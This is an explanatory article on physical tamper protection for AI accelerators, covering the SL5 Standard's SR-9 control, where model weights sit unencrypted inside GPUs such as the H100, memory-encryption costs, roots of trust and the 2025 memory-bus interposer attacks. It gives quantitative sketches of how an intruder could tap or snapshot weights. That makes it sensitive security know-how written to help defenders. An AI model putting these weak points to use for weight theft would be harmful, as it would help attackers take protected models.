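# Tamper protection for the compute cores of AI accelerators

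## What tamper protection is and why AI accelerators need it

Tamper protection is the branch of hardware security that defends a device against people with physical access to it. It uses materials, sensors and automatic responses to keep an intruder from opening the device to read or change its contents, or at least to expose the attempt. Payment terminals, smart cards and military radios have had it for decades. Designers of AI hardware turned to it later, as the chips that run large AI models began to hold some of private companies' most expensive secrets.

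Those chips are AI accelerators, processors that quickly perform the matrix arithmetic in AI models, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The main secret they handle is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. RAND, an American research organisation, focused a 2024 AI security report on protecting the weights because they are the result of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power. The chips also process users' prompts and documents.

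### From the compute die to the rack

A data-centre GPU is a package of several pieces of silicon mounted close together on a shared base that fits in the palm of a hand. At its centre is the compute die, a thin rectangle of silicon with tens of billions of transistors. The largest accelerators have two or more compute dies. The die contains the compute cores, which do the arithmetic and have their own registers and local memory. It also has further areas of SRAM, a fast but small kind of memory. The package also contains a root of trust, a small block that holds the chip's identity keys and checks its firmware at start-up.

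A large model does not fit in on-chip SRAM, so during use its weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An HBM stack consists of memory chips, often eight or twelve, connected by vertical wires through the silicon. The compute die and the stacks sit side by side on the interposer, a thin layer that mainly carries wiring. It provides more than a thousand data lines to each stack, packed far more finely than a circuit board allows, so the memory has to be within millimetres of the die. A substrate under the interposer spreads the connections out to the coarser spacing of the board.

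In most of these packages, the compute die lies face down, with its transistors and wiring towards the interposer and the plain back of the silicon towards the cooler.

The circuit board carries one or more packages, surrounded by voltage regulators and connectors. Boards sit in a tray with host processors, network cards and coolant pipes, and the tray slides into a cabinet called a rack. In the newest designs, fast links join dozens of accelerators in a rack so that they are in effect one machine. One such product, AMD's Helios rack, has 31 terabytes of HBM, according to VentureBeat. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, so a rack of that size has room for about thirty copies. Operators usually spread a large model over many packages, so an intruder who reads a single package may get only part of it.

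The deeper a component sits in the system, the harder it is to reach physically. Opening the rack exposes cables, and pulling out a tray exposes the board. The connections between the compute die and its memory are inside the package, and the registers of a compute core are inside the die.

### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Security engineers distinguish three states of data: stored, in transit and in use. Semiconductor Engineering's *AI/ML Workloads Need Extra Security* applies this distinction to accelerators, whose models and data sets need protection in storage, on the way to and from the accelerator boards, and during processing.

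Ordinary encryption protects data well in storage and in transit. Someone who steals an encrypted drive or taps an encrypted cable cannot read the data without the key. The data can stay encrypted in both cases because nothing needs to process it while it is being stored or sent.

A compute core needs unencrypted numbers to do ordinary arithmetic. Suppose a weight is 3 and the input is 5, so the core should produce 15. A toy cipher hides the weight by adding a secret 7, giving 10. The core multiplies 10 by 5 and gets 50. Subtracting the 7 leaves 43 instead of 15. Real ciphers scramble numbers far more thoroughly, and ordinary multiplication of their output gives a meaningless result.

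In principle, a machine can compute on encrypted data and still get the right answer. In the toy example, someone who had planned ahead would subtract 35 (the secret times the input) to recover it. Homomorphic encryption is a family of ciphers with enough mathematical structure for that kind of planning, so a machine can compute on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result. But published systems for encrypted deep learning have run on the order of a hundred times slower than normal computation, which is too slow for any operator of a large model today. Accelerators therefore decrypt the data, compute on it as plaintext and encrypt the results before sending them out.

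Even conventional encryption around the chip adds overhead. An industry source in Semiconductor Engineering's *Why It's So Hard to Secure AI Chips* says that any protection of the model and the surrounding memory takes up chip area, power and time, and must run at very high performance. The same article says that generative AI chips attract attackers because they process so much data.

Confidential computing runs a workload in hardware-isolated memory that the machine's owner or operator cannot read by software. This protects against a dishonest administrator or a hijacked operating system, but the plaintext is still on the chip, and someone probing the silicon can bypass the software controls. People in the field treat software access and physical probing as separate problems. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from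 industry, government and civil society to rank what AI security most needs. It placed confidential computing fourth in importance and a "tamper-proof secure weight module", which is specialised hardware to guard the weights, eighth. The ranking reflects expert opinion about where effort should go, and whether anyone can build such a module for a full-size accelerator remains an open question.

### Resistance, evidence, detection and response

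"Tamper-proof" is an imprecise term, and engineers mostly avoid it in favor of four narrower ones. Entrust's *Physical Security*, a guide to the company's sealed devices for protecting cryptographic keys, treats these four as standard in the industry.

Tamper resistance is construction that makes intrusion slow, costly or likely to fail, such as the steel door of a safe. No door holds for ever, and testers rate safes by how many minutes they withstand a skilled attack.

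Tamper evidence is construction that leaves a lasting trace of tampering, so it helps only if someone inspects the device. An example is the button on a jam jar lid, which pops up once someone breaks the vacuum.

Tamper detection means sensing the intrusion while it happens. A household burglar alarm does this with a magnetic switch on the window frame.

Tamper response is the automatic action that follows detection. For example, the dye packs that banks hide in bundles of notes ruin the money once a robber carries it out the door. The closest electronic counterpart is zeroization, which erases sensitive data and keys so that nobody can recover them. A device may also disable itself.

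One material can do two of these jobs. Entrust covers the circuitry of its nShield Edge in hard epoxy, which resists an intruder and also shows the damage afterwards. The US standard for testing cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-3, arranges the same ideas in four levels. As AMD's *Physical Security* summarises them, level 1 asks for little beyond production-grade parts, level 2 adds tamper evidence, and level 3 adds strong enclosures that detect tampering at covers and doors and respond by erasing unprotected secrets immediately. Level 4 builds on level 3. (AMD abbreviates these levels as SL1 to SL4. They have no connection with the "SL5" discussed below.)

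Resistance, detection and response depend on one another through time. If an intruder needs a time *T* from the first detectable disturbance to reach the data, the defence works only when

*t*(detect) + *t*(respond) < *T*.

Thicker or harder materials raise *T*, while better sensors and faster erasure lower the left-hand side. A sensor that triggers no response only records a successful theft, and a response that takes longer than *T* erases the data after the intruder has already obtained it.

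Tamper evidence, such as a broken seal, comes too late to prevent the theft of model weights. If the seal is broken on an accelerator that has been running a model, the weights may already have been stolen, and no one can take back a copy. Seals are more useful before a chip enters service, when the worry is that someone has altered it on the way from the factory. The buyer can then reject the chip before loading any weights onto it.

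### Control SR-9 of the SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) applies this vocabulary to the working parts of an accelerator. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels in RAND's 2024 report, and is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable nation-states. The task force is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, and its members include security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also lists chip providers among the participants, and only they can build tamper protection into silicon.

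The document is effectively an early draft. In *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give its version as 0.1, dated March 2026 and updated on June 4, and expect significant refinement. No later version seems to have come out by early December 2026. Adoption is voluntary. The task force aims to give American AI companies the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and version 0.1 concentrates on buildings, staff vetting and hardware, which take years to prepare.

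The standard is an overlay, a set of additions to SP 800-53, which is a large catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The overlay keeps NIST's wording and adds guidance and specific values to 43 controls in 10 families. NIST did not write these additions. It has a separate project for AI overlays on the same catalogue, and it says those are voluntary too.

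SR-9 is one of NIST's controls on supply chain risk. Its one-sentence text requires a tamper protection programme for a system, component or service. The task force's supplemental guidance applies the control to accelerators inside "Weight Enclaves", the isolated networks where an organisation keeps its most sensitive models, and makes three claims.

The opening claim is that compute cores are attractive targets for physical attack because computation needs unencrypted data. That need follows from the arithmetic above and is hard to dispute while homomorphic encryption stays slow. Whether attackers would choose the cores depends on their alternatives. A spy who can bribe an administrator or break into a server has little reason to open a chip, and the guidance cites no case of anyone stealing weights by opening one. But the other controls in the standard are meant to close those easier routes,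 and the better they work, the more attractive the chip becomes by comparison.

The most demanding part of SR-9 extends protection beyond the root of trust to every place where confidential data exists as plaintext. A root of trust is a tiny fraction of a package and holds a few keys, so a designer can surround it with shields and sensors at modest cost. Compute cores and their memories, however, fill much of the die. If the HBM contents are unencrypted, the requirement also covers the stacks and the interposer wiring. The more of the data path a chip maker encrypts, the less wiring and memory it has to protect in this way. Elsewhere, the standard already requires encryption on the links between accelerators.

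The guidance lets organisations choose specific mechanisms based on a risk assessment and their threat model, meaning their account of who might attack and how. Detection mechanisms identify tampering attempts. Response mechanisms "may include" zeroization (erasure), but an organisation could choose another response instead, such as shutting the chip down.

Because SR-9 sets no test level, response time or sensor type for accelerators, two suppliers could offer very different protection and both say that they satisfy it. Other parts of the same document are exact. Encryptors on the lines between facilities must contain modules that meet FIPS 140-3 level 3 or higher. Shielded racks must weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, or meet an equivalent specification. Guards must answer an intrusion alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the secrets.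 Those requirements draw on existing government specifications, but the document names none for the compute cores of an accelerator.

Buyers must specify exactly what tamper protection they need. The standard tells them to write it into their purchase contracts and to approach chip makers before tapeout, when a finished design goes to the factory. A companion control, SR-9(1), asks chip makers to use anti-tamper techniques throughout design, manufacturing and integration, since an attacker who alters the chip in the factory could install a backdoor that bypasses any protection added later. Buyers must also assess a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery. The guidance for that assessment lists three checks, none of which involves trying to open the chip: that the host computer cannot read protected memory, that the chip can prove its identity and configuration cryptographically,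 and that it rejects unsigned firmware.

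## Where model data is unencrypted inside an accelerator

A chip can stop its host computer from reading protected memory and still keep a whole model in that memory as plaintext. SR-9 applies wherever confidential data is in plaintext, so a buyer has to know which parts of the accelerator hold such data. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU introduced in 2022, is a useful example because the company and outside researchers have written about how it handles protected data. Other makers' accelerators may differ in the details.

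### From storage to high-bandwidth memory

A block of weights starts out in an encrypted file on a drive. Under confidential computing, the owner sends the file's key to a confidential virtual machine, an isolated workload on the server's main processor (CPU). According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the owner can do this once the CPU and GPU have passed attestation, in which each chip provides signed evidence of its identity and firmware.

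The virtual machine then decrypts the file. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine in the CPU's memory controller that encrypts data on its way to the server's memory, so at this stage the plaintext stays inside the CPU.

Next, the CPU encrypts the block again with a key it shares with the GPU and puts the result in a "bounce buffer", an area of memory that both chips can reach. The GPU copies the block from there over PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and its add-on devices, and decrypts it on arrival. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the cipher is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. AES-GCM also attaches a tag that exposes any change to the data. Early H100 systems could move only about 4 GB per second this way, because the CPU could not encrypt any faster. Blackwell, the generation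 after the H100's Hopper, can encrypt in the link hardware and skip the buffer if the CPU also supports this.

The GPU writes the decrypted block into its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), where it stays in plaintext because the H100 does not encrypt HBM. The H100's designers considered memory inside the package safe from common physical tools, such as probes that fit between a connector and its socket. Instead of encryption, they relied on hardware firewalls that block the CPU and other GPUs from the protected region. The weights stay in HBM as long as the model is loaded, which can be weeks for a busy service. HBM also holds users' prompts and the model's intermediate results.

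In the H100's standard mode, none of the encryption paths is active (Nertney, 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*), so the weights also cross PCIe as plaintext unless software encrypts them.

### From high-bandwidth memory to the arithmetic units

Model weights are in plaintext all the way from HBM to the arithmetic units. The compute die fetches them from HBM in small blocks. Each block goes first to the L2 cache, which the whole die shares. From there it goes to the local memory of one of the H100's 132 compute cores, then to that core's registers, and finally to the arithmetic units, which multiply the weights by the model's inputs. The on-chip copies last until other data overwrites them, and the originals stay in HBM.

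The table is for a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, so its 70 GB fit in the H100's 80 GB of HBM. The times for the cache, local memory and registers are each one's capacity divided by the HBM's speed of about 3.35 TB per second. They show how long a weight would stay in each memory if weights filled it and streamed through at the HBM's full speed.

| Place | State in confidential mode | Most of the model there at once | How long it stays |
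|---|---|---|---|
| Storage drive | Encrypted | 70 GB | Until someone deletes the file |
| PCIe link | Encrypted | Small blocks | About 18 seconds to load the whole model at 4 GB/s |
| HBM | Plaintext | 70 GB | As long as the model is loaded |
| L2 cache | Plaintext | 50 MB | About 15 microseconds |
| Cores' local memory | Plaintext | 34 MB | About 10 microseconds |
| Registers | Plaintext | 34 MB | About 10 microseconds |
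| Arithmetic units | Plaintext | Under 1 MB | Nanoseconds |

Actual times vary, partly because the on-chip memories also hold inputs and running totals. When work stops, the last data can stay there much longer. *sNPU*, by Feng, Feng and colleagues, cites LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability in chips from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm that let one program read what another had left in an accelerator's local memory. That was a software attack, but it relied on plaintext that had not been cleared.

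The results of the arithmetic go back to HBM, also as plaintext. If the model spans several GPUs, some results then travel over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that any request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted, but they also say that NVLink traffic is unencrypted in Hopper's multi-GPU mode. Blackwell encrypts this traffic. NVLink mostly carries intermediate results when a model is answering users, but it can carry weights and weight updates during training.

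The finished output returns to the CPU encrypted. When the job ends, the operator can reset the GPU. According to Nertney, the reset locks the memory until firmware has scrubbed it, and also clears the registers and SRAM. An intruder who opens a running chip gets in before this reset, so a tamper response needs its own way to erase data.

### What a snapshot or a tap would capture

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce each token, an ordinary "dense" model uses all its weights. At full speed the H100 can read them from HBM in

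70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s ≈ 0.021 seconds.

The whole model can therefore pass through the compute die in about 21 milliseconds. The on-chip memories in the table total about 118 MB, or 0.17% of the model. The proportion is similar in other large accelerators. Feng and colleagues say recent ones have over 100 MB of SRAM and over 50 GB of HBM.

An intruder who could freeze the compute die and read every memory cell on it would get at most 0.17% of the weights, in scattered pieces that nobody could use to run the model. Collecting all the weights would take about 600 such snapshots, each with different weights, and about 600 dies if reading a die destroys it. A snapshot of the HBM would contain the entire model, so as long as HBM is unencrypted, it is a far better target for a single reading than the cores.

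Someone who could continuously record everything that enters the compute die would have the full model after 21 milliseconds, even though the die never holds more than a small fraction of it at once. Recording everything would be hard, because the H100's memory interface has 5,120 data lines, each carrying about 5 gigabits per second. A tap on one line would collect about 14 MB of scattered bits in one pass through the model, then the same bits in the next pass, because the weights stay in the same place in memory. Similarly, if the software divides the weights evenly and gives each core the same share every time, a tap inside a single core would collect about 530 MB before the data repeats. The number of places an intruder can tap therefore matters more than how long the tap lasts.

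Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, so a tap has to run for more tokens to capture all the weights. Some accelerators have no HBM. Groq's first-generation chip, for example, holds weights in about 230 MB of on-chip SRAM, so a 70 GB model needs around 300 chips. The weights stay in SRAM while the model is loaded, and a snapshot of one chip would reveal about 0.3% of the model.

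Newer GPUs complete a full pass faster. StorageReview lists Blackwell Ultra's memory speed as about 8 TB per second, so reading the 70 GB takes about 9 milliseconds. NVIDIA specifies up to 22 TB per second for Rubin, its newest generation, along with 288 GB of HBM and 224 compute cores. Rubin could read the same model in 3.2 milliseconds, and its memory can hold four copies.

These times also limit how long a tamper response can take. If a complete tap is already working, a system that detects it and erases the data within 10 milliseconds would save about half the model on an H100. On a Rubin GPU, the same response would be too late if the intruder could record 22 TB per second. A safer design detects the intrusion while the intruder is still getting to the wires, before any data leaks.

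### Which accelerators encrypt their memory

Whether a GPU encrypts its memory seems to depend on where the memory is. NVIDIA (2025) reports in the release notes for its confidential computing software that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic to its external memory. That GPU's memory chips sit on the circuit board, where the wires to them are comparatively easy to reach. NVIDIA mentions no such encryption in the entries for Hopper and for the B200, a Blackwell GPU with HBM.

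The reasoning behind this is common. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) notes that putting memory in the same package as the processor makes bus snooping harder, so some security analyses treat HBM as trusted. Gu and colleagues exclude opening the package and probing the HBM from their threat model, because the work is difficult and could easily ruin the silicon. Trusting HBM is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about a dishonest technician, but it is a poor assumption for SL5 because nation-states can afford specialist laboratories and spare chips.

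NVIDIA's public documents are less clear about Rubin. On its confidential computing web page, NVIDIA promises protection for "GPU execution, memory, and register states", which could refer to encryption or to firewalls like the H100's. VentureBeat reported that the Rubin rack encrypts every bus across its GPUs, CPUs and NVLink fabric. Encrypted links between chips would stop someone from reading data by tapping a cable, but the weights could still be in plaintext in HBM. A buyer who needs to know whether Rubin encrypts HBM would have to ask NVIDIA and put the answer in the contract.

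### How memory encryption works and what it costs

Research designs for accelerators with untrusted memory mostly use AES in counter mode. As Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, set out, the chip feeds a block's address and version number into the cipher to produce a string of random-looking bits called a pad. It then combines the pad with the data:

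*C* = *P* ⊕ AES(*K*, address ‖ version)

*P* is the plaintext, *C* the encrypted block and *K* the secret key. ‖ means writing one number after the other, and ⊕ (XOR) compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. If the plaintext is 0011 and the pad is 0101, *C* is 0110, and applying the same pad again gives back 0011. The version number goes up with each write, so the chip never uses a pad twice. Because the pad does not depend on the data, the chip can prepare it while the data is arriving from memory, which hides much of the decryption delay.

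With this scheme, the HBM and the wiring to it carry only encrypted data. This reduces the plaintext from 70 GB in several stacks to about 118 MB on the compute die. Feng and colleagues point out that plaintext remains in accelerators' local memory. The die must also hold the key, a few dozen bytes that can decrypt every weight in HBM. The key is an attractive target for an intruder, but a tamper response can destroy it quickly.

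Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, of a report on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEG, estimated the cost of encryption. FlexHEG is a proposal to build hardware that lets AI developers prove how they use their chips. They count about 50 operations per byte for AES, which has 14 rounds of roughly four operations, and half as much again for the authentication tag. That makes 75 operations per byte. They compare the total with the H100's 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second:

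- NVLink: 900 × 10⁹ bytes/s × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%
- HBM: 3,000 × 10⁹ bytes/s × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 11%
- PCIe: 128 × 10⁹ bytes/s × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.5%

The printed PCIe line repeats the HBM figure of 3,000 by mistake. The stated result follows from the 128 GB per second given elsewhere for PCIe. At 3.35 TB per second, the HBM share rises to almost 13%.

Petrie and Aarne offer these as order-of-magnitude figures, and they probably overstate the overhead for a chip with dedicated encryption circuits. An AES engine that processes one 16-byte block per clock cycle at 1.7 gigahertz handles about 27 GB per second, so the H100 would need around 120 of them to keep up with its HBM. Each engine takes very roughly one to two million transistors, so all 120 would use well under 1% of the H100's 80 billion, although they would also need power and space near the memory interface. Rubin would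 need about 800 engines. Encrypting memory traffic at these speeds is feasible with current engineering, since the RTX PRO 6000 already does it at about 1.6 TB per second, roughly half the H100's memory speed.

Detecting changes to the memory requires extra memory traffic. Xuan, Wang and colleagues calculate in *SeDA* that an 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes of data adds 12.5%. In the 70 GB example, that would lengthen a pass from 21 to about 23.5 milliseconds. One tag per 512 bytes would add only 1.6%. The tags detect alteration but don't hide the weights, so a buyer worried only about copying might accept fewer of them.

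Some hardware savings weaken the protection. To avoid building many AES engines, *SeDA* makes one pad for a large block and derives a separate pad for each 16-byte segment by XORing it with numbers generated from the key. In the basic version those numbers are the same for every block, so the pads for any two segment positions always differ by the same amount. Someone who knows the contents of one block can work out that difference and use it to learn how the segments at those positions differ from each other in any other block. In simulations, the group's 2026 design ran 12.3% faster than earlier schemes, but that gain hardly justifies such a leak when the goal is to keep weights from a nation-state.

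Measurements from real products show the slowdown from encrypting the links between chips, but not from encrypting HBM. NVIDIA ran a 397-billion-parameter model on its B300 GPUs with and without confidential mode, and throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5% depending on the load. The company advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, which matches the smaller losses in that range. NVIDIA attributes the loss mainly to the encrypted handover of work from the CPU and to slower transfers between CPU and GPU. At one byte per parameter, the model is too large for one GPU's memory, so the runs must also have included traffic between GPUs.

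### Computing without plaintext

Memory encryption leaves plaintext on the compute die because the cores do arithmetic on unencrypted data. Homomorphic encryption would remove that plaintext too, but with the hundredfold slowdown mentioned earlier. For the 70 GB model, the time per token would rise from 21 milliseconds to about two seconds, and a 500-token answer would take over 17 minutes instead of 10 seconds. Many published systems have been even slower.

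Much of the slowdown comes from noise, a small random error that these ciphers add to each encrypted number. The error grows with every calculation. Before it gets large enough to corrupt the answer, the machine has to refresh the number, which takes far longer than a multiplication. Encrypted numbers also take up more memory than ordinary ones. Steps other than addition and multiplication, such as setting negative values to zero, have to be approximated with many additions and multiplications.

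Most homomorphic encryption systems for AI encrypt the user's input but leave the model's weights in plaintext on the server, because they are usually meant to keep customers' data from the company running the model. Protecting the weights requires encrypting them too, which means each multiplication takes more computation. Someone must also decrypt the output with a key held on another machine, and that machine needs protection too.

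An approach with less overhead splits each number into random shares. A weight of 3 might become 10 and −7, with a fresh random split each time. To multiply it by 5, the chip computes 50 and −35 separately and adds them at the end to get 15. Either share alone looks random, so measuring the power used to process one of them reveals nothing about the weight.

Bild's *Keep It to Yourself* describes a small accelerator that researchers at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab built on this principle. The chip computes inside its memory to save time. It splits the data there into random pieces and encrypts the data that travels between this memory and a larger one. It derives the encryption key from tiny manufacturing variations in its own circuits, a technique known as a physically unclonable function. When the team attacked an unprotected version of the chip, they could reconstruct hidden data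 after about 5,000 attempts. On the protected version, they still couldn't after millions of attempts.

The test involved a small chip meant for personal devices, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a data-centre GPU. Bild reports, without giving measurements, that the protection makes the chip larger, more expensive, somewhat slower and somewhat less energy-efficient. Splitting the weights in two at least doubles the number of multiplications, and splitting the inputs as well at least quadruples it, because each share of a weight must be multiplied by each share of an input. For a GPU that already runs near its limits, this is a much heavier burden than encrypting the HBM.

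Share-splitting is also weaker than homomorphic encryption in that all the shares are on the same chip, so an intruder who can read both 10 and −7 only has to add them. The method defends well against someone who measures the chip from outside or taps a single wire, but an intruder who can read the whole die still gets the weights.

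## What a root of trust protects and what it leaves exposed

Chip makers tend to put their strongest physical protection around the root of trust, a small block that a model's owner relies on when deciding whether to send the chip a decryption key. With that key, the chip decrypts the model's weights and moves them to memory and compute cores outside the block, where the block's own defences do not protect them.

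### From power-on to the data key

An accelerator has to start with the right firmware before anyone can rely on its other protections. The manufacturer signs the firmware with a private key that it keeps secret. Every chip contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one.

NVIDIA has published few details about how the H100 uses these signatures, so Gu and colleagues worked it out from the company's drivers, patents and public talks. A small processor on the GPU starts from code fixed in the silicon and checks the signature on the next piece of firmware before running it. Similar checks follow in a chain ending with SEC2, a processor built for confidential computing. Some boards also have a separate Microchip controller that checks the first piece of firmware a second time.

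Each GPU's identity comes from a secret key that NVIDIA burns into fuses on the chip during manufacturing. Apparently only SEC2 can read this key. At start-up, the GPU combines it with hashes of its firmware to produce an attestation key. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and even a slight change to the file gives a completely different number, so a GPU running different firmware produces a different attestation key.

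The GPU uses this key to sign a report of 64 records, each containing the hash of one component. Software in the confidential virtual machine on the CPU follows a chain of certificates from the GPU up to NVIDIA. It queries an NVIDIA server to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, then compares the hashes with a list of approved values. If everything matches, the owner can release the data key, which decrypts the model file.

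*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes ITX, an experimental set of security features for an accelerator from the British company Graphcore. Its root of trust is on a separate microcontroller beside the accelerator. The model's owner encrypts the model on a trusted machine, uploads it, checks the attestation report and sends the data key, encrypted so that only the microcontroller can decrypt it. The microcontroller then loads the key into encryption engines on the accelerator. The cores request data in one-kilobyte blocks, which the engines decrypt and write to the cores' memory as plaintext.

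### A few keys against gigabytes of weights

By this point the root of trust has finished most of its work. Even if a perfect shield surrounded it, an intruder who could read the cores' memory would get the plaintext without needing a key. The working copy of the data key would also be outside the shield, in the encryption engines.

The two targets, keys and model weights, differ greatly in size. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys that protect a session between the CPU and an H100. At 32 bytes each, they would take up about 1.4 KB. A 70 GB model is about 50 million times larger. A root of trust needs perhaps a square millimetre or two of chip area, whereas the H100's compute die covers about 800 square millimetres and has five HBM stacks beside it, each roughly a square centimetre. Extending a shield from the root of trust to the compute die and memory could be very expensive and make the chip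 hard to cool.

OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust from Google, the non-profit lowRISC and other partners, fits several protections into a small block. It scrambles its memories and randomises its AES calculations so that power measurements reveal less. It also has inputs for alarms from a shield over the circuit, temperature sensors and detectors of sudden changes in voltage or clock speed, though the chip maker is responsible for the analogue sensors themselves. If software does not deal with an alarm in time, the hardware can wipe secrets and reset the chip.

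AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra, a project that specifies a similar block for data-centre chips. The block's firmware can use the keys in its vault but cannot read them, and the hardware clears them when someone switches on debugging. Both projects specify a block that a chip maker places in a larger design, so neither specification covers the compute cores around it.

No maker of data-centre accelerators appears to have published comparable specifications for its compute cores. The closest product is AMD's Versal TR line of smaller chips, which AMD announced in November 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. These chips combine ordinary processors with AI engines, and AMD bonds a second die full of sensors over the entire back of the main one. The sensor die detects physical attacks, and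 the chip will not start if someone has damaged or removed the sensor die.

AMD expects samples in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028. The chips perform up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a little under a fifth as many as the H100. A manufacturer is therefore willing to cover a whole compute die, but AMD does not say in the announcement whether the chip erases its data if an attack begins while it is running.

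### How NVIDIA divides trust between CPU and GPU

NVIDIA's confidential computing needs a CPU with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware area that isolates a workload from the rest of the machine. The TEE must be either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, and the confidential virtual machine runs inside it. This virtual machine holds the owner's code and data before they go to the GPU, and it contains the NVIDIA driver that negotiates the 44 keys. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who breaks into this virtual machine effectively breaks the GPU's protection too.

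The model's owner therefore has to trust two chips from different companies and everything in the virtual machine, but not the rest of the server. The threat model allows for an attacker who controls the server's operating system, monitors and alters traffic between the CPU and GPU, installs other firmware on the GPU, or pulls the GPU out of its slot.

The root of trust's protection stops at the chip package, since Gu and colleagues put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. NVIDIA also offers no guarantee against an attacker who stops the system from working.

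Within those limits, the barriers against software seem to work well, though outsiders cannot check them fully. Gu and colleagues read all 16 MB of the H100's main control area from the host, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the roughly four million reads returned zero. Another 1,042 locations still returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what most of the control registers do. The group also found that some information about commands, such as their order in a queue, passed between the chips unencrypted. These findings do not show what someone could read with a probe inside the package.

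### Accelerators that do not rely on the CPU

A model's owner has to trust fewer components if the accelerator can receive encrypted data directly. ITX does this for Graphcore's GC200, and *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) does it for Huawei's Ascend 910A. In both designs, the server's CPU handles only encrypted weights and prompts. Dhar and colleagues argue that relying on a CPU's TEE adds a lot of hardware and software that an attacker might break.

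ITX relies on the GC200's unusual memory, which keeps plaintext on the compute die because the chip has about 900 MB of SRAM spread across its 1,472 cores and no HBM. ITX's additions took up less than 1% of the chip and slowed training by less than 5%. But a 70 GB model would need at least 78 such chips to fit entirely in their SRAM, and the prototype does not encrypt the links between accelerators.

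ASCEND-CC addresses a different problem, which is that the host can normally access the Ascend 910A's 32 GB of HBM. The accelerator removes the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting the model and the user's data there, and it encrypts the results before restoring access. Dhar and colleagues changed the firmware but not the hardware, and measured slowdowns of 0.91% on a small language model and 0.028% on one with 8 billion parameters.

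Neither design defends against someone who opens the chip:

| | NVIDIA H100 | ITX | ASCEND-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware the owner must trust | CPU and GPU | Accelerator, root-of-trust and control chips, and the links between them | Accelerator |
| Where the weights are in plaintext | CPU, HBM and compute die | Compute die | HBM and compute die |
| Assumption about physical attack | Nobody opens the package | Nobody extracts secrets from the accelerator or root-of-trust packages | The accelerator is trustworthy, and side channels are out of scope |

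Side channels are indirect leaks, such as changes in a chip's power use. Vaswani and colleagues likewise put power analysis and physical probes on the accelerator "generally out of scope", although they wanted some protection against glitching, which means disturbing a chip so that it makes an error. They acknowledge that their prototype's root of trust is a separate chip, so the data keys have to cross the board to reach the accelerator, and someone could attack that link. A later version could avoid this by moving the root of trust onto the accelerator's die.

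Leaving out the CPU removes one place where an intruder could find the weights, and it ends a dependence on the CPU that proved fragile in 2025. The accelerator still needs just as much tamper protection as before.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

That year researchers published three attacks on the memory of CPUs with TEEs. All three used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. The attackers needed both physical access, to install the interposer, and control of the server's software, which is roughly what a dishonest cloud operator would have.

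CPU makers had expected memory encryption to make such tapping useless. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies deterministic encryption as a major cause of its failure. As long as the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer who has seen how a zero looks at a certain address can recognise a zero there later. The counter-mode scheme that research accelerators use avoids this by adding a version number that changes with every write.

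Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an interposer that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. The interposer made two memory addresses lead to the same physical location. As Intel (2025) acknowledged, this let the researchers read and write memory protected by SGX, Intel's TEE for individual programs. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, instead recorded the encrypted traffic and built a dictionary linking ciphertexts to the unencrypted data. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, says the interposers for the two attacks cost $50 to $1,000.

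Both worked on DDR4, an older type of server memory. TEE.fail extended the WireTap approach to the newer, faster DDR5. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *Poster*, a summary of their work, that hobbyists could assemble the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier researchers had put the cost of tapping a memory bus at about $170,000.

The group extracted an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel rated as fully up to date. The key let them sign false reports for SGX and TDX on any computer. On AMD's recent Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine, even though AMD had added a feature to hide ciphertexts from the host.

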